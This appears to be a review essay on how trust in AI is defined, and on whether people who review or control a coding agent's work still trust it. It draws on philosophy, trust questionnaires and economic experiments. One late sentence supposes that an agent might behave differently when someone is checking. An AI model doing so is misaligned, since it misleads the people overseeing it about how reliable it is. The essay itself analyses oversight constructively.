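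*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) includes a table that compares seven definitions by five features: an expectation, a specific trustee, future actions, positive outcomes, and risk or vulnerability. Only the 1995 and 2004 definitions have all five. These two look identical in the table because it does not record whether a definition treats trust as an attitude or a willingness, or how it deals with oversight. Leaving this out is reasonable when showing what definitions have in common, but these differences matter to someone who reviews an agent's work.

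Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found that articles on software development rarely define trust. Some articles with co-authors at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon measure trust by how widely developers adopt an assistant, or by how much of its code they accept.

Baltes and colleagues object that time pressure, the task and the possible consequences also affect what developers accept, and that a high acceptance rate does not show that developers' trust is appropriate. They also point out that many developers use AI assistants while distrusting their accuracy. Lee and See made a similar argument about reliance two decades earlier.

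Another reason to doubt acceptance rates is that they can be almost the same whether or not a team checks the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, four of which have serious faults. A team that reads every change but rejects only the three serious faults it notices accepts 97% of the work, compared with 100% for a team that accepts everything unread.

Baltes and colleagues contrast the 1995 definition, which separates trust from monitoring, with the view of some philosophers that a person cannot be betrayed by someone she monitors. They think the 1995 model can account for this intuition, because an employee may see an employer who constantly monitors her as less benevolent. But in this example the employee loses trust in the employer who monitors her. The example doesn't show whether the employer trusts the employee less by monitoring her, which is what the philosophers' view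 is about.

### Does the "Trust Us" model reconcile the definitions?

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski and colleagues connect the 1995 and 2004 definitions by treating trust as an intention that results from weighing perceived trustworthiness, an attitude, against perceived risk. When they apply the model, they compare the gains and losses a person expects from using the AI (perceived trustworthiness) with those the person expects from not using it (perceived risk), and the result is either yes or no.

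In one of their examples, a driver is on her way to work when an accident has blocked every lane of the interstate. A good navigation system tells her to take the next exit. She decides not to trust it because she expects to arrive early if she stays on her usual road and late if she follows the system. If she had predicted both outcomes accurately, she would have taken the exit.

The model can explain some mistakes that people make even when their attitude to a system is well calibrated. For example, a driver may judge an outdated navigation system quite accurately but follow it anyway because she underestimates her own ability to find the way.

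The model fits Lee and See's definition well, since they too thought that trust combines with other attitudes to form an intention to rely. It fits Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition less well. In their account, a person compares trust with perceived risk, and the result is risk-taking. When Wisniewski and colleagues quote this passage, they insert "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust", which makes trust the result of the comparison instead of one of the things compared.

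The change in definition matters when there is oversight. Suppose a team's own developers could write each code change without serious faults for $60 more than the agent charges. An unreviewed change from the agent brings an expected loss of $80, so the manager keeps the work with her developers. With review, the total falls to $50, and she gives the work to the agent. On the "Trust Us" model, she now trusts the agent, though she didn't before. Yet the agent hasn't improved, and she would still refuse its unreviewed work. On the 1995 definition, her trust hasn't changed, and the review has only made the risk acceptable.

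So the model puts an attitude and an intention in a sensible order but doesn't reconcile the two definitions. The intention at the end of the model depends on the available oversight, whereas the willingness that Mayer and colleagues defined does not. Wisniewski and colleagues quote the phrase about monitoring and control but never discuss it.

Wisniewski and colleagues give an example that involves checking. A homeowner says she trusts her security cameras to detect intruders while she is away for a month, but asks a friend to stop by and make sure everything is secure. They suggest that her words and actions may conflict. Under Lee and See's definition, the two need not conflict, because she can think well of the cameras and still want a second check on something as valuable as her home. Under the 1995 definition, the answer depends on whether she would have left without the friend's help.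 Her request contradicts her words only if checking counts against trust, as it does under a definition that excludes checking.

### What trust questionnaires ask

If trust is an attitude, researchers cannot observe it directly in behaviour, so they usually ask people about it. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the questionnaire now used most often in research on AI, though they wrote it for automation in general. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. None of the 12 mentions checking or overriding the system.

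Scharowski and colleagues replaced the word "system" with "AI" in the questionnaire and tested it with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot, one of which worked well while the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The questionnaire clearly distinguishes working systems from failing ones. The average trust score was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, and 4.10 for the working car and 2.06 for the failing one.

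It is less clear whether the scale measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, so they treated them as opposite ends of a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted their data better. They recommend reporting a score for each, but the evidence for this is moderate. With two factors, one measure of fit, the root mean square error of approximation, improved from 0.157 to 0.103 but still missed their target of less than 0.06. They also acknowledge that the two factors may only reflect differences in how people respond to positive and negative wording.

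Separating trust from distrust matters for oversight because Scharowski and colleagues associate monitoring with distrust. They say that someone who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references has both high trust and high distrust. Functional specificity offers a simpler description, in which the person trusts the chatbot highly with poems and very little with references. A single scale for each task would capture that. Someone who both trusts and distrusts a chatbot with the same task would be a better test of whether the two attitudes are separate.

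Respondents only watched and could not intervene, and Scharowski and colleagues do not report telling them whether anyone could brake the car or check the chatbot's answers. When rating their confidence in the car, one respondent might picture a driver ready to brake, while another might picture no driver at all.

These assumptions could change the scores even when people agree about the facts. If a coding agent's changes are sound 96% of the time and a reviewer catches three in four serious faults, the reviewed work is sound 99% of the time. A developer thinking of the agent alone might rate their confidence in "the AI" differently from a colleague thinking of the reviewed work. On Lee and See's definition only the agent should count, but the questionnaire has no instruction to leave the reviewer out. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for conclusions about how much people trust AI in absolute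 terms than for comparisons between a good system and a bad one, provided that people make similar assumptions about both systems.

Mayer and Davis's scale addresses monitoring more explicitly, since for one of its statements respondents must imagine that they cannot monitor the trustee. A researcher could add a similar instruction to Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, or ask for ratings both with and without the chance to intervene.

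Surveys of the general public try to measure trust in absolute terms. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They report in their summary that 54% are "wary about trusting AI". The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI".

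Gillespie and colleagues report that in advanced economies, 39% of people trust AI and three in five are "unwilling or unsure" about trusting it. The two groups add up to about 100%, so the second seems to include people who have not made up their minds.

The word "unwilling" suggests that trust is a willingness, which is closer to the organisational definitions than to Lee and See's. But Gillespie and colleagues attach no condition about monitoring or control to the 54% in their summary. Someone might let AI draft an email that she reads before sending, but refuse to let it send emails by itself. She could reasonably call herself either willing or unwilling to trust AI. Without knowing what oversight people had in mind, we can't tell how many would still be willing to use AI if they couldn't check it.

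The survey also covers how employees use AI, and those answers are more informative about oversight. Two in three employees report having relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half say they have made mistakes at work because of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found similar levels of trust in AI at work and in AI generally. If 54 in 100 employees are wary and 66 in 100 have relied on unevaluated output, at least 20 in 100 have done so despite being wary. This is consistent with Lee and See's definition, since these employees may have a poor opinion of AI but rely on it because they are short of time.

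## Is it still trust if the trustor checks and can intervene?

A developer who reads every change a coding agent makes still relies on it, because she lets it write the code and misses some of its faults. Several philosophers would say she doesn't trust it, or trusts it only a little. Some researchers who study software agents and online trade would instead count her confidence in the review as part of her trust.

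### Why checking might rule out trust

Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) shaped much of the later philosophy of trust. For Baier, trusting someone means letting them take care of something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. A parent can't list everything a babysitter might face, so she leaves many decisions to him. But his discretion has limits. In Baier's example, if the babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions.

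If a parent leaves a babysitter instructions for every half hour, then calls to enforce them, the babysitter has almost nothing to decide, so the parent is trusting him with little. This objection applies more to control than to monitoring. Baier later described trusting as including a willingness to wait a while before asking for an account of what was done, which allows checking afterwards.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a definition of trust that applies to monitoring: trusting something to do a task means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes checks the ground before each step, so she relies on the ground when she puts her weight on it but doesn't trust it. She trusts firm ground, which she walks across while thinking about something else.

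Nguyen uses his own car accident to show that this attitude differs from a good opinion of the trustee. Another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have judged their goodwill the same way, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them. He calls this losing his trust. The example is persuasive, though someone who defines trust as a good opinion could say that he kept his trust and became anxious.

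In *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (2010), the philosopher of technology Mariarosaria Taddeo describes a trustor that saves effort in two ways, by delegating a task and by not having to supervise how the trustee performs it. A team that reads all of its coding agent's changes saves time on writing code but still spends time supervising. With Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi, Taddeo later argued that organisations should rely on AI in cybersecurity while keeping control over it, rather than trust it, because attackers can tamper with these systems in ways that are hard to notice.

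Ferrario, Loi and Viganò developed a layered model of trust in *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019). In 2021 they published a version for medical AI, which Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues quote in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023). In that version, a physician trusts a system if she is willing to rely on it "without intentionally generating and/or processing further information" about its capabilities. At first she merely relies on it, updating her beliefs about its performance as she uses it and talks to experts and other users. Trust begins when she stops updating those beliefs and just relies on the system. This "simple trust" becomes "reflective trust" if she also believes that it is justified.

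These accounts support roughly the same argument:

1. People can rely on something without trusting it.
2. Trust adds a kind of handing over. The trustor stops asking whether the trustee will come through, or leaves the trustee to decide how.
3. A trustor who monitors the trustee is still asking, and one who controls the trustee has kept some of the decisions.
4. So, to the extent that she monitors or controls the trustee, she relies on it without trusting it.

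None of these authors makes quite this argument, and combining their accounts hides a difference between them. Suppose a team never reads its agent's changes but can undo any of them with one command. The team has a lot of control but does no monitoring. It trusts the agent under the 2021 definition, and also on Nguyen's account if it puts the agent's reliability out of mind. On Baier's account, trust depends on whether the team uses the command to overrule the agent's choices.

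The weakest step is the claim that trust adds handing over to reliance. Most philosophers agree that trust adds something, as Zanotti and colleagues report, but they disagree about what. Baier herself thought it was an assumption of goodwill. Katherine Hawley thought it was a belief that the trustee has made a commitment, which the trustor then relies on the trustee to fulfil. A client can believe that her accountant is well disposed towards her and committed to filing an accurate tax return, and still read the return before she signs it.

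Zanotti and colleagues ask whether the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They think the discussion soon becomes a clash of intuitions, because people don't agree in advance about which relationships involve trust. But some cases are clearer. A doctor might expect an AI system to be wrong one time in five, but follow its recommendation unchecked because twelve patients are waiting. It would be strange to say that she began to trust it when the queue got long. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that she relies on the system out of resignation rather than willingly. But then trust requires a favourable attitude, which she can lack even when she doesn't monitor the system.

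### Which checks leave the question closed?

Nguyen's account allows more checking than his title suggests. He describes an attitude made up of two dispositions, one to accept immediately that the trustee will do the task and the other to turn away questions about that acceptance. Both can vary in strength, and both can persist after an interruption. For example, someone might trust a friend on film trivia in general and still question what the friend says about the cast of one film.

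He also distinguishes general questions from particular ones. A memory researcher may spend her career studying how fallible memory is and admit that her own is fallible too. She still trusts her memory if she acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast or her doctor's appointment.

For example, one team might test its coding agent on a standard set of problems every month but merge each change unread, while another reads every change but never runs a general test. Both teams monitor their agents, but only the first can have the unquestioning attitude towards individual changes.

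Nguyen thinks this attitude is one form of trust, alongside others that involve goodwill or commitment. So his account implies only that a developer who questions every change lacks this kind of trust in the agent. She may still have another kind, if software can be trusted in that way.

### Counting the controls as part of trust

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study cooperation between people and software agents, use "control" in *Trust and Control* (2000) to mean both monitoring whether the trustee has done the task and intervening if it hasn't. They accept that control is at odds with trust in the strict sense, meaning trust in the other agent. But they think a decision to rely on someone depends on a broader trust in the whole arrangement, and that controls can make this broader trust sufficient when strict trust alone would not be.

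In related work they give a formula for the degree of trust. It multiplies how strongly the trustor believes that the trustee has the opportunity to do the task (*o*), is able to do it (*a*) and will in fact do it (*w*):

degree of trust = *o* × *a* × *w*

Suppose a manager puts these at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 for a coding agent. Her degree of trust is their product, about 0.96. If she requires at least 0.98 before she hands over the work, she won't hand it to this agent. Because the factors are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. If she puts the agent's ability at 0.5, her trust can't exceed 0.5, however willing the agent seems.

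Yao-Hua Tan and Walter Thoen had a similar idea about trade between strangers. Exporters have long sold goods to foreign buyers they know nothing about, with the help of documents such as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the exporter proves that the goods are on their way. In *Toward a Generic Model of Trust for Electronic Commerce* (2000), Tan and Thoen separate the two sources of a trader's confidence:

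transaction trust = party trust + control trust

Party trust is trust in the other trader, and control trust is trust in the mechanisms that make the deal safe. A trader goes ahead if the two together exceed a threshold, which depends on what she could gain and lose. An exporter with no party trust may still ship if she has enough control trust.

The plus sign is hard to take literally. If 96% of an agent's changes are sound and a reviewer catches 75% of the serious faults, adding the two figures gives 171%. For probabilities, a better formula is:

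combined = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Here *p* is the share of changes that are sound and *c* is the share of faults that the review catches. With these figures, the chance that a change does no harm is 0.99, of which the review contributes only 0.03. If just 80% of the changes were sound, the same review would contribute 0.15. How much the control adds therefore depends on how good the trustee is. Tan and Thoen's formula is most useful as a reminder that one source of confidence can make up for a lack of the other.

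A single total can also hide how much the result depends on review. An agent whose changes are sound 80% of the time, with a review that catches 95% of the faults, also reaches 0.99. Without review, one team's work would be 96% sound and the other's 80%. Definitions that include monitoring and control would be misleading if they gave only the total, but Castelfranchi and Falcone, like Tan and Thoen, keep the components separate.

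This makes their disagreement with the philosophers smaller than it looks. Both sides accept that a person can decide to rely on a trustee because of the controls around it, and that this differs from having confidence in the trustee alone. They disagree about which of the two should be called simply "trust". They also differ in that Castelfranchi and Falcone base strict trust on beliefs about the trustee, whereas Nguyen defines trust as a way of not thinking about it. A manager who puts an agent at 0.96 and reads everything it writes has a fairly high degree of trust by Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula and almost none by Nguyen's definition.

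### A babysitter, a surgeon and an auditor

Suppose a parent trusts a babysitter and phones home once, at nine o'clock. On Nguyen's account, she can still trust him, since a person disposed not to ask questions may occasionally ask one. The 2021 definition fits the case less well. Read strictly, it implies that if she phones to find out how the babysitter is managing, she stops trusting him at nine and perhaps starts again a few minutes later. For Baier, the call matters mainly if the parent uses it to take decisions back, for instance by telling him to put the child to bed immediately.

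Her reason for phoning also matters. She may want to say good night to her child, or to mention that the cough medicine is in the fridge. If the babysitter is new, she may be learning what he is like. If she phones to listen for a party, distrust is a good explanation.

Surgical teams often run through a safety checklist before the first incision to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the site on the body. A surgeon who trusts her colleague completely will still do this out of duty or habit, and the checklist covers her own work as well as his.

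A check is evidence of distrust only if people who distrust the trustee are more likely to make it. Suppose one parent in five distrusts her babysitter, and 60% of the distrustful parents phone home, compared with 30% of the others. Then a parent who phones has a one in three chance of being distrustful, up from one in five. If a hospital requires surgeons to use a checklist, both trusting and distrustful surgeons use it, so an observer can't tell from its use which surgeons are distrustful.

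Someone who thinks that checking excludes trust might reply that the surgeon uses the checklist to confirm that this is the right patient, not to check on the colleague, and can do so without doubting anyone. That seems correct, but the reply doesn't cover a code review that company rules require, because the purpose of the review is to check whether the agent has done its job. A developer may carry out such a review while fully expecting to find nothing, so she checks the agent's work without having a questioning attitude. Nguyen could say that she trusts the agent, while on Taddeo's account she doesn't, because she is supervising it.

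The case is harder when a bank trusts its auditor because a regulator inspects the auditor. The bank doesn't gather information about the auditor or give it orders, so it meets both Nguyen's conditions for trust and those of Ferrario and colleagues, but its confidence still depends on the regulator's oversight.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) discusses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees may find him reliable, but if they know his motive, they don't trust him, and he can disappoint them but not betray them.

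The bank's position therefore depends on whether the inspections make the auditor careful or only show that it is. If the auditor is careful only because it fears the regulator, the bank is in the same position as these employees and has, in Tan and Thoen's terms, control trust. If the auditor would be careful anyway, the regulator's findings give the bank a reason to trust the auditor, and so support its party trust.

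The bank also has to trust the regulator. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control always requires new trust, either in the controls or in whoever operates them. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about distrust. A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience is trusting her experience. If trust were possible only where nobody was checking, an auditor might never qualify for it, but the chain of inspectors would still have to end with someone nobody inspects.

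Oversight by one party can thus support trust by another. The European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Zanotti and colleagues defend, list human oversight among their requirements. This requirement need not conflict with trust, because the people who oversee a system may not be the people who trust it. For example, a patient may trust a diagnostic system without questioning its results because she knows that the hospital's doctors check them.

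### Does partial trust solve the problem?

Someone who thinks that checking excludes trust can avoid some awkward conclusions by saying that checking reduces trust instead of ending it. The numbered version of the argument already allows for degrees of trust with the phrase "to the extent". But it isn't obvious how to measure the trust that remains.

The expected loss that remains after review, which was $20 per change in the earlier example, doesn't measure trust, because someone can be exposed to loss without trusting. Nguyen describes a beginner halfway up a climbing wall who is full of doubt even though she depends on her rope, and on the person holding it, to save her life. The developer might similarly worry about the faults she missed.

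Dividing trust by task works better. A developer who merges an agent's tests unread but reads all its payment code trusts the agent to write tests but not payment code, and we can tell this from what the developer reviews.

Trust can also be partial because the disposition behind it is weak. One developer looks into a change only if an automated test fails, while another does so whenever a variable has an odd name. Both usually merge the agent's work unread, but the second developer questions it much more readily, so on Nguyen's account she trusts the agent less. A researcher could measure this by planting small irregularities and recording which ones each developer investigates.

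The idea of partial trust therefore answers the complaint that the excluding view is all or nothing, but it doesn't help with the client who reads her tax return before signing. She may have no doubts about her accountant and read the return because she is legally responsible for it. Saying that she only partly trusts the accountant would attribute to her a doubt she doesn't have.

### Can someone trust and distrust the same system?

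Perhaps checking expresses distrust, but a person can distrust something without trusting it any less. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, take this idea from a 1998 article by Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies. On their account, trust grows from expecting helpful actions and distrust from expecting harmful ones. A person with little trust lacks hope and confidence, whereas a person with a lot of distrust is wary and vigilant. Someone with a lot of both pursues opportunities with the other party while continually monitoring the risks, like a team that gives its coding agent more work every month and still reads all of its output.

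Both expectations can be high when they concern different things, as when someone trusts a chatbot with poems but not with references. They can't vary independently when they concern the same thing. A developer who thinks a change has a 96% chance of being sound must think it has a 4% chance of being unsound, so a second scale would add nothing. But her feelings may be less consistent than her estimates, so she could be both confident and uneasy.

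The evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions is mixed. Peters and Visser cite an analysis of Jian and colleagues' 12-statement questionnaire in which the trust and distrust statements formed separate factors. They also cite studies of online banking and shopping with similar results. Again, the factors may be separate because people respond differently to positive and negative wording. Peters and Visser also report a critic's view that work on the two-dimensional approach, at least in organisational research, mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them.

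The banking study suggests a better test. It used people's intention to use online banking as the outcome for both trust and distrust, but proposed that future studies of distrust look at how much people monitor instead. If trust predicted how much work a team gives its agent, and distrust predicted how much of that work the team reads, that would be a good reason to measure trust and distrust separately.

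Peters and Visser also argue that Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model gives no basis for reducing overtrust. They want people to follow an AI system when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. More trust would help people who use AI too little. People who rely on it too much, they argue, need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, since a lower willingness to rely would just reduce reliance across the board. They say that trust as the model defines it doesn't include this ability, because the definition holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control".

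They are right that a willingness is not an ability to spot errors, but that would be just as true if Mayer and colleagues had left the phrase out of their definition, as Rousseau and her co-authors did in 1998.

The conclusion about the whole model goes too far, because in the model the trustor revises her view of the trustee after seeing the outcome. If a developer reads an agent's changes, finds more faults than she expected and lowers her opinion of its ability, she is correcting her overtrust as the model describes.

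Distrust wouldn't supply the missing ability either. It can give someone a reason to look, but she also needs access and skill to find anything. A wary manager who can't read code is no better at picking out faulty changes than a relaxed one, and will probably reject more of the good changes along with the bad.

Paaßen and colleagues describe three models of how trust and distrust relate, which they take from Jörn Basel and Rolf Brühl:

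- Trust and distrust are opposites, so a person who has one lacks the other.
- They are opposites with a neutral zone between them, where a person is suspicious and looks for information.
- They are separate but related dimensions, and a person can have both.

Paaßen and colleagues accept the model with two separate dimensions, at least in principle. But the neutral zone seems to better describe a team that reads the first 50 changes from a new agent, because the team is reading them to decide what to think. A team that still reads everything after a year of mostly good results might fit the model with two dimensions better.

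They also doubt that Lewicki and colleagues' idea of distrust suits AI, because it involves suspecting the other party of sinister intentions. Their own term, "healthy distrust", means a careful or negative stance towards a particular way of using AI. Suppose a health insurer sets premiums with a scoring system that independent agencies have certified. An applicant may reasonably distrust this practice because the insurer profits if the system overestimates her risk of illness. Monitoring the system more closely might not reassure her, since she objects to who is using it and why.

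Paaßen and colleagues add, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that people take a risk only if they have some say in the decision. The applicant has none, so she faces a danger rather than a risk, and it makes no sense to expect her to trust the system. This complicates the claim that control excludes trust. Controlling what the trustee does may leave less to entrust to it, but a person who can't choose whether to depend on it may not be able to trust it at all.

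They also suggest that human overseers need some distrust, because they have to anticipate failures in order to intervene. This stretches the meaning of "distrust", because anyone who knowingly makes herself vulnerable also anticipates that the trustee might fail. Nearly all trust would then contain distrust. A reviewer only needs to know that her reviews are worth the effort, and she can act on that without feeling wary of the agent.

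### If people can only rely on AI

Some philosophers would say that the developer never trusted the agent, whether or not she reads its work. Ryan argues that a trustee must be capable of betrayal and must act out of goodwill or a commitment to the trustor. AI systems have no feelings about the people who use them, and nobody can hold a system morally responsible for what it does. A person who calculates that a system will probably perform well is therefore relying on it rather than trusting it.

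Not everyone accepts this. Nguyen thinks people can feel betrayed by a rope, or by their own failing memory, because they had made it part of how they act. Ferrario (2025) finds in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that accounts based on rational choice and on motives are both difficult to apply to people's dealings with AI.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) concede that Ryan's side may be right about what trust is, but reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

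But if the objection is correct, we can replace "trust" with "reliance without checking" throughout. The argument that checking excludes trust then becomes trivial, because someone who checks is not relying without checking. Castelfranchi and Falcone could agree and add that this person relies on the agent and the review together, which would leave no dispute about the word.

If a coding agent has no motives of its own, one worry about control also disappears. Potter's employer is a poor object of trust because fear of sanctions has replaced a better motive. A reviewer can't replace a good motive with a bad one in an agent that has none. The agent might still behave differently when someone is checking, but that would affect how reliable it is and not whether it means well.

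The team would still have to find out how much it checks, whether it would use the agent if it couldn't check, and whether either is wise. It would also need a word for what people expect of the agent. Two developers might merge the agent's changes unread, one because she is sure they are fine and the other because she has no time. Both rely on the agent without checking, but if the company offered them an extra hour a day, only the second would be likely to spend it on reviews. The attitude Lee and See describe accounts for that difference, whether or not "trust" is the right name for it.

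Ryan does accept that people can trust the developers of an AI system and the organisations that deploy it. A team may therefore trust its agent's supplier while checking the agent. If the supplier has disclosed that 4% of the agent's changes contain a serious fault, the team may be reviewing the changes because it believes the supplier.

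## Do controls weaken trust or make it easier?

Tan and Thoen add a trader's trust in the other party to her trust in the controls, as if changing one did not affect the other. That may be wrong, because a contract, a camera or a code review could change both what the trustor thinks of the trustee and how the trustee behaves.

Researchers usually treat this question as a dispute between two hypotheses. According to the substitution hypothesis, control serves the same purpose as trust and displaces it. According to the complementarity hypothesis, control limits what the trustor can lose, so she can start dealing with someone she has no reason to trust yet and learn whether he is trustworthy. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes the dispute as it applies to contracts between firms.

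Both hypotheses are compatible with people cooperating more after someone adds a control. They differ on whether the control weakens trust or makes it easier, and this difference is clearest once the control is gone.

| | Substitution | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| While the control is in place | Trust in the trustee stagnates or falls | Trust in the trustee grows with experience |
| After someone removes it | People cooperate less than if they had never had it | People cooperate more than if they had never had it |

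In a weaker kind of substitution, a person with plenty of control needs less trust. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis described a bridging mechanism of this kind in 2007, and it doesn't imply that control damages trust.

In *Between Trust and Control* (1998), an article about alliances between companies, T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng treated trust and control as separate sources of a firm's confidence that its partner will cooperate, so more of one need not mean less of the other. They thought the effect of control on trust depends on the type of control. Strict rules and targets tend to undermine trust, whereas "social control", in which the partners set goals together and develop shared norms, tends to build it. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result unless a researcher classifies the control before seeing its effect.

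### What good conduct reveals under supervision

*How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes an early experiment on this question that Lloyd Strickland ran in 1958. Participants played a supervisor evaluating two fictitious subordinates, one of whom the supervisor had monitored more than the other. The subordinates had completed similar tasks, but participants trusted the less monitored one more, apparently because they attributed the other's performance to the monitoring.

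That can be good reasoning. Suppose half of all workers always do a job properly, while the other half do it properly 95% of the time when supervised and 40% of the time when not. A supervisor sees a worker do the job properly five times in a row. If he knew she was watching, the chance that he is in the reliable half rises from 50% to only 56%, but if he thought nobody would look, it rises to 99%.

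The supervisor sees the same five pieces of work in both cases, but she learns less in the first case because the worker knew about the supervision and may have adjusted to it. A hidden camera would avoid this loss of information, though hidden cameras have other problems.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested the effect of contracts in 2002 with a game that Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes. The first player has $8. She can keep it, or hand it to a second player, which triples the money to $24. He can then split it equally, or keep $20 and leave her $4. If she thinks he will split it with probability *p*, handing over the money pays on average when:

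12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 8

This is true if *p* is greater than one half. A binding contract makes *p* equal to 1, so she doesn't need any opinion about him.

In some pairs, the first player learned that the second had opted for a binding contract, then learned after two rounds that he had rejected it. The share of first players who handed over the money fell from 100% to about 40%. In pairs that never had a contract, about 86% of first players handed it over at the start, and the share did not fall like this in the third round. People who had lost a contract therefore cooperated much less than people who had never had one, as the substitution hypothesis predicts.

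Part of the fall may have come from how the contracts ended, since a player who turns down a contract he accepted earlier gives his partner a new reason to suspect him. A contract that expired might do less damage. Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding contracts, such as verbal promises, which set expectations without forcing people to meet them. When someone keeps a promise he could have broken, his partner gets some evidence that he can be trusted.

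Schweitzer and his co-authors found that people made the opposite mistake. In their first study, 80 pairs played at least ten rounds of a similar game. The first player started each round with five points and could pass some to her partner. Each point she passed became four, and he decided how many to return. In about half of the pairs, both players knew in advance whether she would see his decision in that round.

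In 88% of the rounds where the partner knew the first player would see his decision, he returned more than she had passed. That fell to 35% when he knew she wouldn't see it. First players passed points almost as often in rounds they couldn't observe (83%) as in rounds they could (94%), and the difference was not statistically significant. They made a return of more than 80% on the points they passed in observed rounds, but on average they broke even or lost points in the others.

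Good behaviour under observation even made first players more trusting. In the second and third studies, each time a first player saw her partner comply, she became about four percentage points more likely to pass him points in a later round that she couldn't observe. Each breach she saw made her 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so. Some players may have kept passing points just to avoid giving offence. But in the second study the first players also predicted what their partners would do, and their predictions became more optimistic as they saw more compliance. Many of them therefore seem to have been misled.

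Strickland's participants discounted good conduct under supervision, while these players took it nearly at face value. This may be because Strickland asked people to compare two workers who differed mainly in how closely the supervisor had watched them, which made the supervision hard to overlook. A player with a single partner has no such comparison to make. If this explanation is right, people can allow for a control when they judge someone's conduct, but often don't think to do so.

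Schweitzer's team cites Mayer and colleagues' 1995 article for its definition of trust but leaves out the phrase about monitoring and control. The team then counts passing points as "trusting behavior" only in rounds that the first player can't observe, so its measure includes the condition omitted from its definition.

### When control makes people behave worse

In all of these experiments, control mainly affects what the trustor can learn. It may also change how the trustee wants to behave.

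Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, in effect a worker, had 120 points and could give some to another, in effect a boss, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the boss could either set a minimum or leave the choice open. When the minimum was 10 points, workers gave between 17 and 18 on average if the boss set it and about 23 if the boss didn't. The minimum stopped selfish workers from giving nothing, but the boss lost more than that gained because other workers gave less. Many workers said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

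The size of this effect is in doubt. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment several times and reported in 2012 that the effect was mostly small.

A worker might also resent the limit itself, whoever imposed it. *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feeling distrusted. In its laboratory experiment, two workers had unequal responsibility for a manager's earnings, and either the manager or a random device decided who got less. A worker's wage did not depend on her share. Workers with the smaller share put in less effort if the manager had chosen them for it than if chance had. Learning that they were the more trusted worker increased workers' effort, but this effect was smaller and less robust.

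This supports only one part of Falk and Kosfeld's explanation, because being given less responsibility is different from being monitored. But that part is the important one here, because it suggests that people respond to what a decision implies about them. If so, a check a company applies to everyone should do less harm than one a manager applies only to a particular employee.

Either mechanism can easily occur without the other. In Strickland's experiment, the trustee behaved well, but the trustor inferred little from it. In Falk and Kosfeld's, the trustee's behavior got worse. A manager could address the first problem by recording what workers do when they don't expect a check, but doing so might make the second worse.

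### Contracts between companies

Laboratory games last about an hour and involve strangers, so it is useful to look at studies of real business relationships too. These tend to support the view that contracts and trust reinforce each other. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who asked whether formal contracts and informal cooperation replace or reinforce each other. In 2015, Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau combined 149 studies of relationships between organisations and found that contracts and trust generally go together, and that both are associated with better performance and less opportunism.

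But these are mostly correlations, and it's hard to tell which way the causation runs. Companies that already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a detailed contract. Low trust can also lead to control, which would make control look more harmful to trust than it is. In a simulation of virtual teams, *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on the Decision to Electronically Monitor* found that managers were more likely to choose richer electronic monitoring when they had less trust in a subordinate, where trust meant a reasoned judgement of the subordinate's reliability.

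Distinguishing the kinds of trust that controls affect reconciles the findings better. *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) studied companies that had been in dispute with each other. Contract clauses that controlled the other side's conduct were associated with more trust in its competence but less trust in its goodwill, and overall the companies were less likely to continue working together. Clauses that coordinated the work were associated with more trust in competence and a higher chance of continuing.

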